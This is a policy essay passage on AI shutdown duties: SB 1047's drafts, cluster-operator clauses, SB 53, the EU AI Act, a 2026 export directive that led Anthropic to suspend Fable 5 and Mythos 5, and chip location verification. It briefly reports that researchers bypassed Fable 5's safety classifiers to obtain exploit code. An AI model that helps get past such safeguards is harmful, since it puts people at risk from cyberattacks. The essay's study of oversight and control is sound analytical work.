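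The bill applied only to very large models. The final text defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators that June, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing used to train any model that existed then. The bill aimed to prevent disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

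### What the final text required

A full shutdown, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) finally defined it, meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned too lightly to create a new covered model. Almost any version of the model therefore counted if a developer controlled it.

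The bill required developers to have this capability before they began training, and to write a safety protocol describing in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown. They had to publish the protocol but could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The state's Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

Another clause required a developer stopping a model to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly affect security, the economy, or public health or safety in California. If an electricity company relied on the model to balance its grid, for example, the developer might have needed to warn it first. The clause did not specify how much weight to give this risk, and it did not forbid disruptive shutdowns.

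The bill let developers decide when they would shut a model down, but required them to implement their protocol as written. If a developer had promised to stop its model if attackers were using it to break into power stations, and then left it running, the Attorney General could have sued. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. A developer could have promised very little, but a court judging whether it had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its competitors.

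The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, points out that developers could choose how to carry out a shutdown. A company that runs its model in data centres might stop the running programs and block new ones from starting. It might halt a training run and keep the latest saved copy of the weights. The definition did not require developers to delete the weights, so they could resume later.

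The bill did not define "controlled", which left some uncertainty. A developer clearly controls a model that it runs on rented chips and clearly does not control a copy that a stranger has downloaded. But developers also license models to cloud companies, which run them for their own customers. Whether the developer controls those copies might depend on whether its contract lets it withdraw them. The definition also uses "a developer" where other clauses use "the developer", so read literally, it could include a copy belonging to a rival that had also trained a covered model. The section-by-section summary takes the phrase to mean the model's own developer, and a court would probably have agreed.

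### How the definition changed

The version of 20 March 2024 went much further. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes that version's "kill switch" as the ability to stop a model and all its copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices". By this account, the ability covered computers regardless of who owned them.

| Version (2024) | Developers who needed the capability | What it had to stop | Did it reach a copy downloaded under a standard open licence? |
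|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Those who could not rule out dangerous capabilities | All copies and derivatives, on all computers | Yes |
| 5 June | Those who could not rule out dangerous capabilities | Copies and derivatives on the computers of the original developer or of any cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | No |
| 18 June amendments | All developers of covered models | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that a developer controlled | Probably not |
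| Final, August | All developers of covered models | Training, and models and derivatives that a developer controlled | No |

The June 5 version limited the duty to computers belonging to the original developer or to the operator of a computing cluster, a large group of networked machines like those that cloud companies rent out. It also exempted any model with a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, such as one that anyone can accept by downloading the model.

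At the hearing on 18 June, the Assembly committee proposed replacing this definition with a simpler one. The new version introduced the word "controlled" but applied it only to derivatives, so the second item on the list was "a covered model". It also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so a developer that could halt training but not the finished model might have argued that this was enough. The final text corrected both points and added the clause on critical infrastructure.

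Later versions of the bill applied the duty to more developers, though to fewer copies of their models. In the first two versions in the table, a developer was exempt if it showed that its model had no dangerous capabilities and would not come close to having them. The Assembly committee removed that exemption, partly because developers would have had to judge a model before it existed. Every developer of a covered model then needed a way to shut it down.

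### The objection about open-weight models

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, argued that it would make developers build shutdown capabilities into their models and that this would impede open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run. The Chamber also complained that developers might be liable for uses they could not control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the Chamber's argument, reports that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers.

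The objection is strong against the March version. A developer that had to be able to stop every copy of a model could not have published its weights, because nobody can recall weights from thousands of strangers' computers. But the duty lapsed once testing after training showed that the model had no dangerous capabilities. The March version would therefore have prevented open release only of models that failed this test or that nobody could confidently say had passed.

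The bill already contained the exception for licences when the Chamber made the argument quoted by the Assembly committee. The Chamber called the exception hard to interpret and inadequate, and it was right that the exception was hard to interpret. If a company gave its weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, the exception would not have applied, because the company would have granted those licences at its discretion. The company would therefore have needed a way to stop any copy that a researcher ran on a rented cluster. The exception would not have covered a stolen copy either, because a stolen copy had no licence. But it did cover the ordinary case, in which anyone may download the weights on the same terms.

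The claim about shutdown is wrong under the bill's final text, which would have required a developer that published its weights to be able to shut down only the copies it still controlled. In June, the committee had already assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The committee's draft supported that assurance less clearly than the final text did, because it referred to "a covered model" without qualification.

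The Chamber's complaint about liability is harder to dismiss. The final bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, including a copy fine-tuned by someone else, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do to a model before releasing it, since the developer could never take it back. According to the section-by-section summary, however, ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care.

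In June, the Assembly committee noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing used to train it, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee estimated that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The bill might well have discouraged some open-weight releases for this reason, but restricting what a company may publish doesn't install a shutdown mechanism on anyone's computer.

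### Who gains what power

The final text of SB 1047 gave the developer the power to shut down its own copies of a model. Because the developer operated those copies, no government, vendor or other outsider gained that power. The closest comparison in the encryption debate is a company that keeps spare keys to its own employees' laptops, a practice that critics of key escrow accept.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to shut down its model, but not to build any way for others to read users' conversations or alter the weights. The Attorney General could have read the protocol to learn when the developer planned to shut the model down, but could not have shut it down directly.

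The bill required a developer to have the shutdown capability but let it decide when to use it, within the limits of its protocol. In the March and June versions, the remedies a court could order included a full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights. The final text omitted both, but it let the Attorney General seek an injunction, so a court might still have ordered a developer to stop a model.

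Someone who stole the developer's administrative login could have taken the model offline for everyone who used it through the developer's service. The developer could have restarted it after regaining control. This risk exists without any law, because a company that runs a service can always turn it off. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down "promptly" might have increased the risk slightly by encouraging them to replace several separate procedures with one command. A developer could have required two employees to approve that command, though this would have delayed a shutdown somewhat.

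The main objections to escrow therefore mostly do not apply here. The final text did not require a database of other people's keys or a component on other people's machines, and it did not leave several governments competing for access. But a shutdown would not have affected stolen weights. The bill required the developer to report their theft as a safety incident within 72 hours, and by then the thief might be running a copy that nobody else could stop.

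### If the duty had covered copies that others run

The answers change if the developer must be able to stop every copy, as in the March version of the bill, because the person running a downloaded copy is its operator and the developer is an outsider.

The developer could not meet such a duty by putting an off-switch in the downloaded file, because whoever has the weights can choose the software that runs them. If that software needed the developer's permission each time it started, the user could delete the check or write another program. The developer would need a control that the user could not remove. It might encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips that hold the decryption key internally and require a fresh licence, or it might rely on an off-switch in the chip itself. Either approach would give the developer lasting control over other people's machines, and the release would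 no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

A hospital might download a model so that patient records never leave the building. To keep the model running, it would now have to renew a licence with the developer or accept the developer's stop orders. The developer would probably also need a register of who was running each copy, including modified ones. The June 5 text still counted a model as a derivative after fine-tuning with up to a quarter of the original training compute, so the developer would have had to track each model through many owners and alterations.

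If the developer's key were stolen or lost, the dangers would be the same as with a chip off-switch, and they would extend to every copy of the model, including the hospital's. If the developer enforced the duty through software updates, a thief might also be able to alter the models. Governments would also have reason to quarrel, because a German company running an American model would depend on a developer that has to obey American courts.

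That would be exceptional access in the wide sense, even though a private company would hold the key and the bill would still call it the developer's shutdown capability. As with chip off-switches, the main objections to escrow would apply to some degree, except the one based on forward secrecy.

Some copies run by others would have posed a milder version of the problem. Under the June 5 text, a developer might have asked each business partner to agree by contract to stop the model on request. A partner could break that agreement, so the developer would have had no access without the partner's cooperation. It is unclear whether such an agreement would have counted as the "capability" the bill required.

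### The clause on computing clusters

SB 1047 also placed a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, theoretically able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and usable for training AI. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model a "covered model" under the bill.

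The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any machines a customer was using to train or run models under that customer's control. This duty applied when the customer used enough computing to train a covered model.

This clause grew broader as the bill advanced. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version required the ability to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The final text dropped the emergency condition. It also applied to any model the customer controlled, not only covered models, and to models in use as well as in training. The section-by-section summary omits this duty, though it describes the others on cluster operators.

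This comes closer to exceptional access because the cloud company runs the chips, while the customer runs the model and is responsible for it. The law would have required the cloud company, an outsider to the customer, to have a permanent means of stopping the model without the customer's cooperation, which meets most of the wide definition.

The cloud company can already shut a customer down, however, because it owns the machines. Its contracts usually also let it suspend a customer who fails to pay, breaks the rules on acceptable use or endangers its systems. A large customer can now try to negotiate a long notice period, or a system that the provider cannot interrupt on its own. The bill would have required the provider to keep a way to stop the customer promptly, whatever the customer was willing to pay.

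A cloud company can shut down a customer's computation without being able to see what it is. Some chips can keep a customer's data encrypted even while processing it, so the company's staff cannot read the data but can still cut the power. The clause therefore did not require cloud companies to be able to read their customers' models.

Someone who stole the provider's administrative credentials could interrupt many customers at once. A customer that saves its training progress every hour would lose at most an hour's work each time, plus the time until the machines came back. The interruption could matter much more for a customer serving a model to a hospital. This danger exists today, since providers already have such credentials, but the bill would have prevented providers from removing it by designing a service they could not stop.

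The clause was also vaguer than the one for developers. Cluster operators did not have to publish the conditions for a shutdown or consider its effects on critical infrastructure, and customers had no right under the clause to notice or appeal. The bill's definition of "full shutdown" also fitted cluster operators badly, because it referred to models that a developer controls, and a cloud customer running a model may not be its developer. A better draft could have copied the safeguards from the developers' clause and restored the limit to emergencies. The maximum penalty for a cluster operator was only $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million in total for related violations.

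### Shutdown in later laws

After the veto, Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which mostly required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed that they also disclose whether they could promptly shut down copies of models that they owned and controlled. The committee emphasised that, unlike SB 1047, this would not require developers to have that ability, so a developer without it could have complied by saying so publicly.

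The committee limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control because it reasoned that a developer cannot fully shut down an open-weight model. The proposal would have given no one new power over a model. At most, customers and officials would have learned which developers had prepared for an emergency.

California appears to have dropped the shutdown proposal and settled for telling the public about risks. The legislature amended the bill again on 5 September, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists its main requirements without mentioning shutdown. Newsom signed it on 29 September. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's guide, names four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing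 a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical incidents. Neither summary covers every detail of the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, took a similar approach. The Assembly committee's comparison of the two bills mentions safety protocols, incident reports and independent audits in the New York bill, but no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

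The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a different kind of stop function in "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

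SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep a switch for its own copies, whereas Article 14 requires the provider to give one to its customer, the deployer, which uses the system and is therefore its operator. If a factory shuts down the system that controls its machinery, this does not stop the same system in another factory. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state serves a similar purpose to SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure, but at the level of engineering. For example, a robot arm should not drop what it is carrying when someone presses the button.

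Article 14 gives neither the provider nor a regulator a credential for stopping the system remotely. Someone who stole one factory's controls could halt that factory's system but would gain no power over anyone else's. A provider that wanted to stop all its customers' systems remotely would have to build that function separately and persuade the customers to accept it.

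## Government orders to use a power a company already has

A shutdown capability that stays with the developer gives no outsider a credential, but a government can order the developer to use it, which is a form of compelled assistance. If officials can get a model switched off by sending a letter, its users may not care that the officials hold no credential. This is the strongest objection to treating developer-held control as harmless, and the US government's actions in June 2026 demonstrated the problem.

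### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

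On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. This covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

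Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, and in principle Americans could have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day and left its other models running. This was its only quick way to comply, so the order affected many more people than its wording required. A company that could sort its users by nationality would have cut off fewer people, but it would first have had to collect proof of identity from every user.

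The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that eight other models, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

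Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so it is hard to judge which side was right about the danger.

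On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign staff use the model. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The controls thus lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. News reports give the length as two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), roughly two and a half weeks (S&P Global) and about three weeks (DW). Two weeks is right only for the approved organisations that got Mythos 5 back early.

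The government also obtained several promises. According to Lutnick's final letter, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. The directive restricted who could use two models, but the bargaining that followed also changed how one of them behaved. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also offered officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

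### An order that no court reviewed

The legal basis for the directive was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and on a rule that lets the export control bureau tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and its earlier advice, given in 2009, 2011 and 2014, was that using software remotely without receiving the code was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

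On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they also asked whether he had skipped consultation and public notice that the statute requires. In July, Kessler told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other departments.

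Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided whether the government had the power it had used.

### Apple's signature

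Anthropic could comply through a control it used every day, but ten years earlier the government had asked Apple for software that did not yet exist. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI had the gunman's iPhone but could not unlock it. A court ordered Apple to build a version of the phone's operating system without the protections against guessing the passcode, so that the FBI could try one passcode after another. The court acted under the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that gives federal judges a general power to issue orders in support of their work.

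Apple already had the key used to sign iPhone system software. An iPhone accepts only system software signed with that key, so the FBI could not have installed its own version even if its programmers had written one. The order therefore required Apple both to write the software and to sign it.

Apple refused, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that nobody could reliably contain such a tool once it existed. He was partly wrong about the engineering, since Apple could have tied the software to one phone's identifier, and the signature would have stopped anyone from adapting it to another phone. His worry about precedent was stronger, because if one court could order this, others could too, and Apple would have had to keep using its signing key for police work. Matthew Green later raised much the same problem about Stefan Savage's design for unlocking phones.

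The FBI bought a way into the phone from another supplier and dropped the case before a court settled the question. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) concludes that the government's power to compel changes to a product's security has practical limits. The case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it ended when the FBI no longer needed Apple's help.

### What a chip vendor could sign

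AI chip vendors hold a similar power, because a chip loads protected firmware only if the vendor has signed it. Owners cannot replace that firmware with their own, but the vendor can sign any version, including one a government has ordered it to write.

The hardware already in the chip limits what an update can do. Firmware usually helps start the chip and manage its speed and power, so a new version could slow the chip, halt it, or keep it from starting without a fresh licence, as in Petrie's earlier proposal for an off-switch. An update could also make a chip report more about itself. If the firmware can access the chip's memory, a malicious version might copy the owner's data.

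An off-switch installed by an update would be easier for a determined owner to break, because an update cannot add circuits such as the security blocks in Petrie's later design.

The update also has to reach the chip. The FBI had the gunman's phone in its possession, but a government that wants to disable chips abroad does not have them. Data-centre operators generally choose when to install new firmware, and they can keep a machine offline or leave it on an old version. Some chips cannot return to an older version after an upgrade, but that does not force anyone to upgrade. Like a stop command, a compelled update would work poorly against smugglers and well against customers who maintain their machines properly. Those customers might then stop installing updates, leaving security flaws unrepaired.

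Attestation would help an owner only a little. It could show that the firmware had changed, but the new version would carry the vendor's genuine signature, and the owner would have to reverse-engineer the code to learn what it did.

David Reber's claim that NVIDIA's chips have no kill switch is consistent with this, because a chip can lack one while its maker keeps the means to add one later. However, an order to add one would resemble the order to Apple more than the letter to Anthropic. Engineers would have to write, test and distribute new code, which would give the company time to go to court.

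### The Pentagon's opposite worry

The Pentagon feared that a supplier might withdraw or alter a system the armed forces depended on. Anthropic said that the military and intelligence agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would exclude it from defence work.

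The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave the company an "operational veto" over military operations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a March court declaration. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had never been able to make Claude stop working, change its behavior or shut off the military's access.

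Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, states that the Pentagon ran Claude through a partner's platform. Once the model was in a classified system, Anthropic had no access to it, could not see how anyone used it, and had no technical means to disable or alter it. The company could influence the model only before deployment, and the government tested every version before using it. These are a litigant's claims about its own product, but they are specific, and the Pentagon was in a good position to dispute them.

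Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's work after issuing the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case required an "adversary", while the one in Washington covered anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive.

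The Washington ruling is compatible with what Ramasamy said about access. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A company shapes a model's design before handing it over, so it needs no remote switch to manipulate that design. It can also decline to supply the next version. A customer has some protection against both if it tests each new version and can keep the old one, though its system will gradually fall behind if it does.

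The same arrangement protects a customer from compelled assistance. If Anthropic could not disable the Pentagon's copies, no government could have forced it to, and a thief with the company's passwords could not have disabled them either.

Most customers had no such protection in June. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control and keep open-weight models in reserve.

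### Is this exceptional access by proxy?

For a Canadian company that used Fable 5, the events of 12 June had much the same effect as a remote off-switch in Washington. Anthropic already had the necessary credential, so the government did not need one, and the threat of prosecution made refusal unrealistic. On this view, any control that a developer keeps over its models gives the state exceptional access by proxy, because the state can force the company to use it.

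Later events gave this view some support. The White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' release. Having issued one order, the government may now be able to limit releases just by asking.

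The opposing view is that an order differs from a key because it must go through people who can read it, dispute it and tell others about it. Anthropic published its objections the same day, and within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By contrast, the owner of a Clipper telephone would never have known that officials had used the escrowed key.

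The order also created no new credential and did not require anyone to add code to other people's machines. A criminal impersonating the government would have had to forge a letter and fool Anthropic's lawyers, and the company could have restored service as soon as it discovered the fraud. The objections to escrow about complexity and concentrated credentials therefore do not apply to the order itself, though the company's own administrative login remains as attractive a target for theft as before. The objection about competing governments applies in full, because a company must obey whichever governments can punish it.

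An order to stop a popular service is unusually hard to hide. If a government ordered a company to copy one user's conversations, the user would notice nothing. Some laws also let governments forbid companies to disclose an order. Compelled assistance is therefore much closer to key escrow when officials want information than when they want to stop a service.

The right to go to court also gives limited help, because a directive can end before a court rules on it. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won a preliminary order against one of the designations on 26 March, four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. That was fast for litigation, but the June directive lasted only 18 days.

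### What a shutdown duty would have added

One way to test the two views is to look at the June directive, which shows what the state can do about a model that runs on the developer's own service when no law requires a shutdown capability. SB 1047 had never become law, and no other legislation required Anthropic to have such a capability. Anthropic still shut the models down within hours, using the ordinary control that any company has over its own service, which S&P Global calls a "kill switch".

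The argument about proxies should not count against SB 1047's final text, which covered only copies that a developer controlled. If it did, every e-mail provider and online bank would also be an exceptional access mechanism, because a government can order those companies to suspend accounts. A broad reading of export law made the June directive possible, and the remedy is a clearer statute with notice, evidence and a quick appeal. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

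But the reassuring view also depends on an assumption, that the company would have had the power anyway. Sometimes it would not:

| Where the model or chip runs | Could an order to the company stop it without a shutdown duty? | What a duty to keep that power would add |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | Yes, as in June 2026 | Little, except perhaps speed |
| On a cloud company's machines | Usually, through the cloud company | It would stop the company from offering a service that it could not interrupt |
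| On a customer's isolated network | No, if the company has no access | A lasting remote control over the customer's copy |
| On a stranger's computer, from published weights | No | The same, if anyone could build it |
| On a chip with vendor-signed firmware | Only if the owner installs a new version | A switch ready for use before any order arrives |

In the first row, a government that orders a shutdown uses a power that the company already has for commercial reasons. In most of the other rows, a duty would preserve or create a power that the company might otherwise have given up, and the state could then use that power by compelling the company's assistance. This problem was mild in SB 1047's clause on computing clusters and severe in the bill's March version.

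Chip vendors already have part of the power to disable chips they have sold. They hold the keys that sign updates, so a government could order a disabling update tomorrow, but it would have to wait for engineers to write the code and for owners to install it. A law that required vendors to build an off switch into the chips in advance would remove most of that delay, leaving vendors much less opportunity to object.

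## Verifying where chips are

Location verification lets a government or vendor learn roughly where an AI chip is, but gives them no way to stop it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers usually get round the restrictions through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has very limited resources for tracing smuggled chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill on location verification, the advocacy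 group CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

### Measuring distance by delay

The most discussed technical method relies on the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
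3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against that chip's public key.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a response in advance. The signature shows that the response came from this particular chip, so the owner cannot use one chip left in Malaysia to respond for others that have gone to China.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general:

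maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) / 2

If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign, the limit in this example falls to 800 km. Ignoring the signing time gives a looser limit that is still correct.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow one proves very little. Cables rarely run straight and routers delay traffic, so a chip usually looks further away than it is, even when its owner is honest. An owner can add more delay but cannot make light travel faster. A smuggler could place a computer next to the landmark server and have it forward the random number to a chip in China, but the forwarding would make the reply late.

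A cautious verifier would assume a higher speed, because radio signals cross open air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, and Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The method is much harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, and the chip might take longer than that just to sign its reply.

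CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). At the same cautious signal speed, a strict limit of 80 km requires a round trip of about 0.5 milliseconds, so the figure probably assumes either a server very close to the chip or an estimate that allows for normal network delays. Such an estimate is less secure than a strict limit because the chip's owner can distort it by slowing some replies. But officials enforcing an export ban seldom need to know which city a chip is in, as long as it is not in China.

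### What a thief could do with the chip's key

A thief who extracted one chip's private key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia and have that computer answer on behalf of a chip in China. The thief would have to repeat the work for every chip, probably with laboratory equipment. The manufacturer's own key is more valuable because the manufacturer uses it to certify that each chip's key is genuine. Someone who stole it could certify a new key in any chip's name and give false locations for any number of chips.

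Neither key would let the thief control a chip. The chip uses its private key to sign statements about itself and does not accept commands signed with that key. The theft would mainly harm the government that wanted the restriction, as would copying a licence key in Petrie's off-switch.

Some customers who send sensitive data to a rented chip already use attestation to check that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. Someone who extracted a chip's attestation key could pass off an ordinary computer as a secure chip and collect the data that customers sent to it. That risk exists without any location check, but if location checks relied on the same key, smugglers would have an additional reason to extract it.

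An attacker could also break into the verifier's records and learn where the chips are, including those in government or military data centres. The owners could not make those locations secret again. They could move the chips, but a large data centre stays where it is for years.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has been considering location verification since May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after the law took effect to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. A July redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later advanced the bill, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

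By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Act in the final defence package. Her sources described the changes to it as minimal. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, so the most detailed recent version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June. It differs a good deal from his first bill:

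| | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
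| Later additions | Commerce must require any further mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nobody may read the Act as directing Commerce to require them |

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Secretary names. The requirement covers chips designed or marketed for data centres when someone exports them or transfers them abroad, but not chips in the United States.

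One of the four ways to comply with the June text is a periodic audit or inventory where the chips should be. This needs no software or credential, and it can work well if the inspector chooses which chips to check. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre have gone to China. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

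Another method is attestation in the ordinary sense, a statement from a company. An American cloud provider running a data centre in Malaysia could confirm that all its chips are accounted for, if it also certifies that it has continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce may accept statements from other entities it considers reliable, but American companies qualify more easily than foreign competitors.

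The text also permits signal timing through a "trusted landmark server", without specifying who must trust it or who runs it. It allows any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a buyer in Malaysia might have to answer pings while one in Britain might need only an annual inventory.

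### Reports and the register

The 2025 bill required a company to report credible information that something was wrong. The June text let Commerce decide whether to impose this duty, since its final rule "may include" it, but broadened what could trigger a report. Commerce could require one because a check had failed to confirm that everything was in order.

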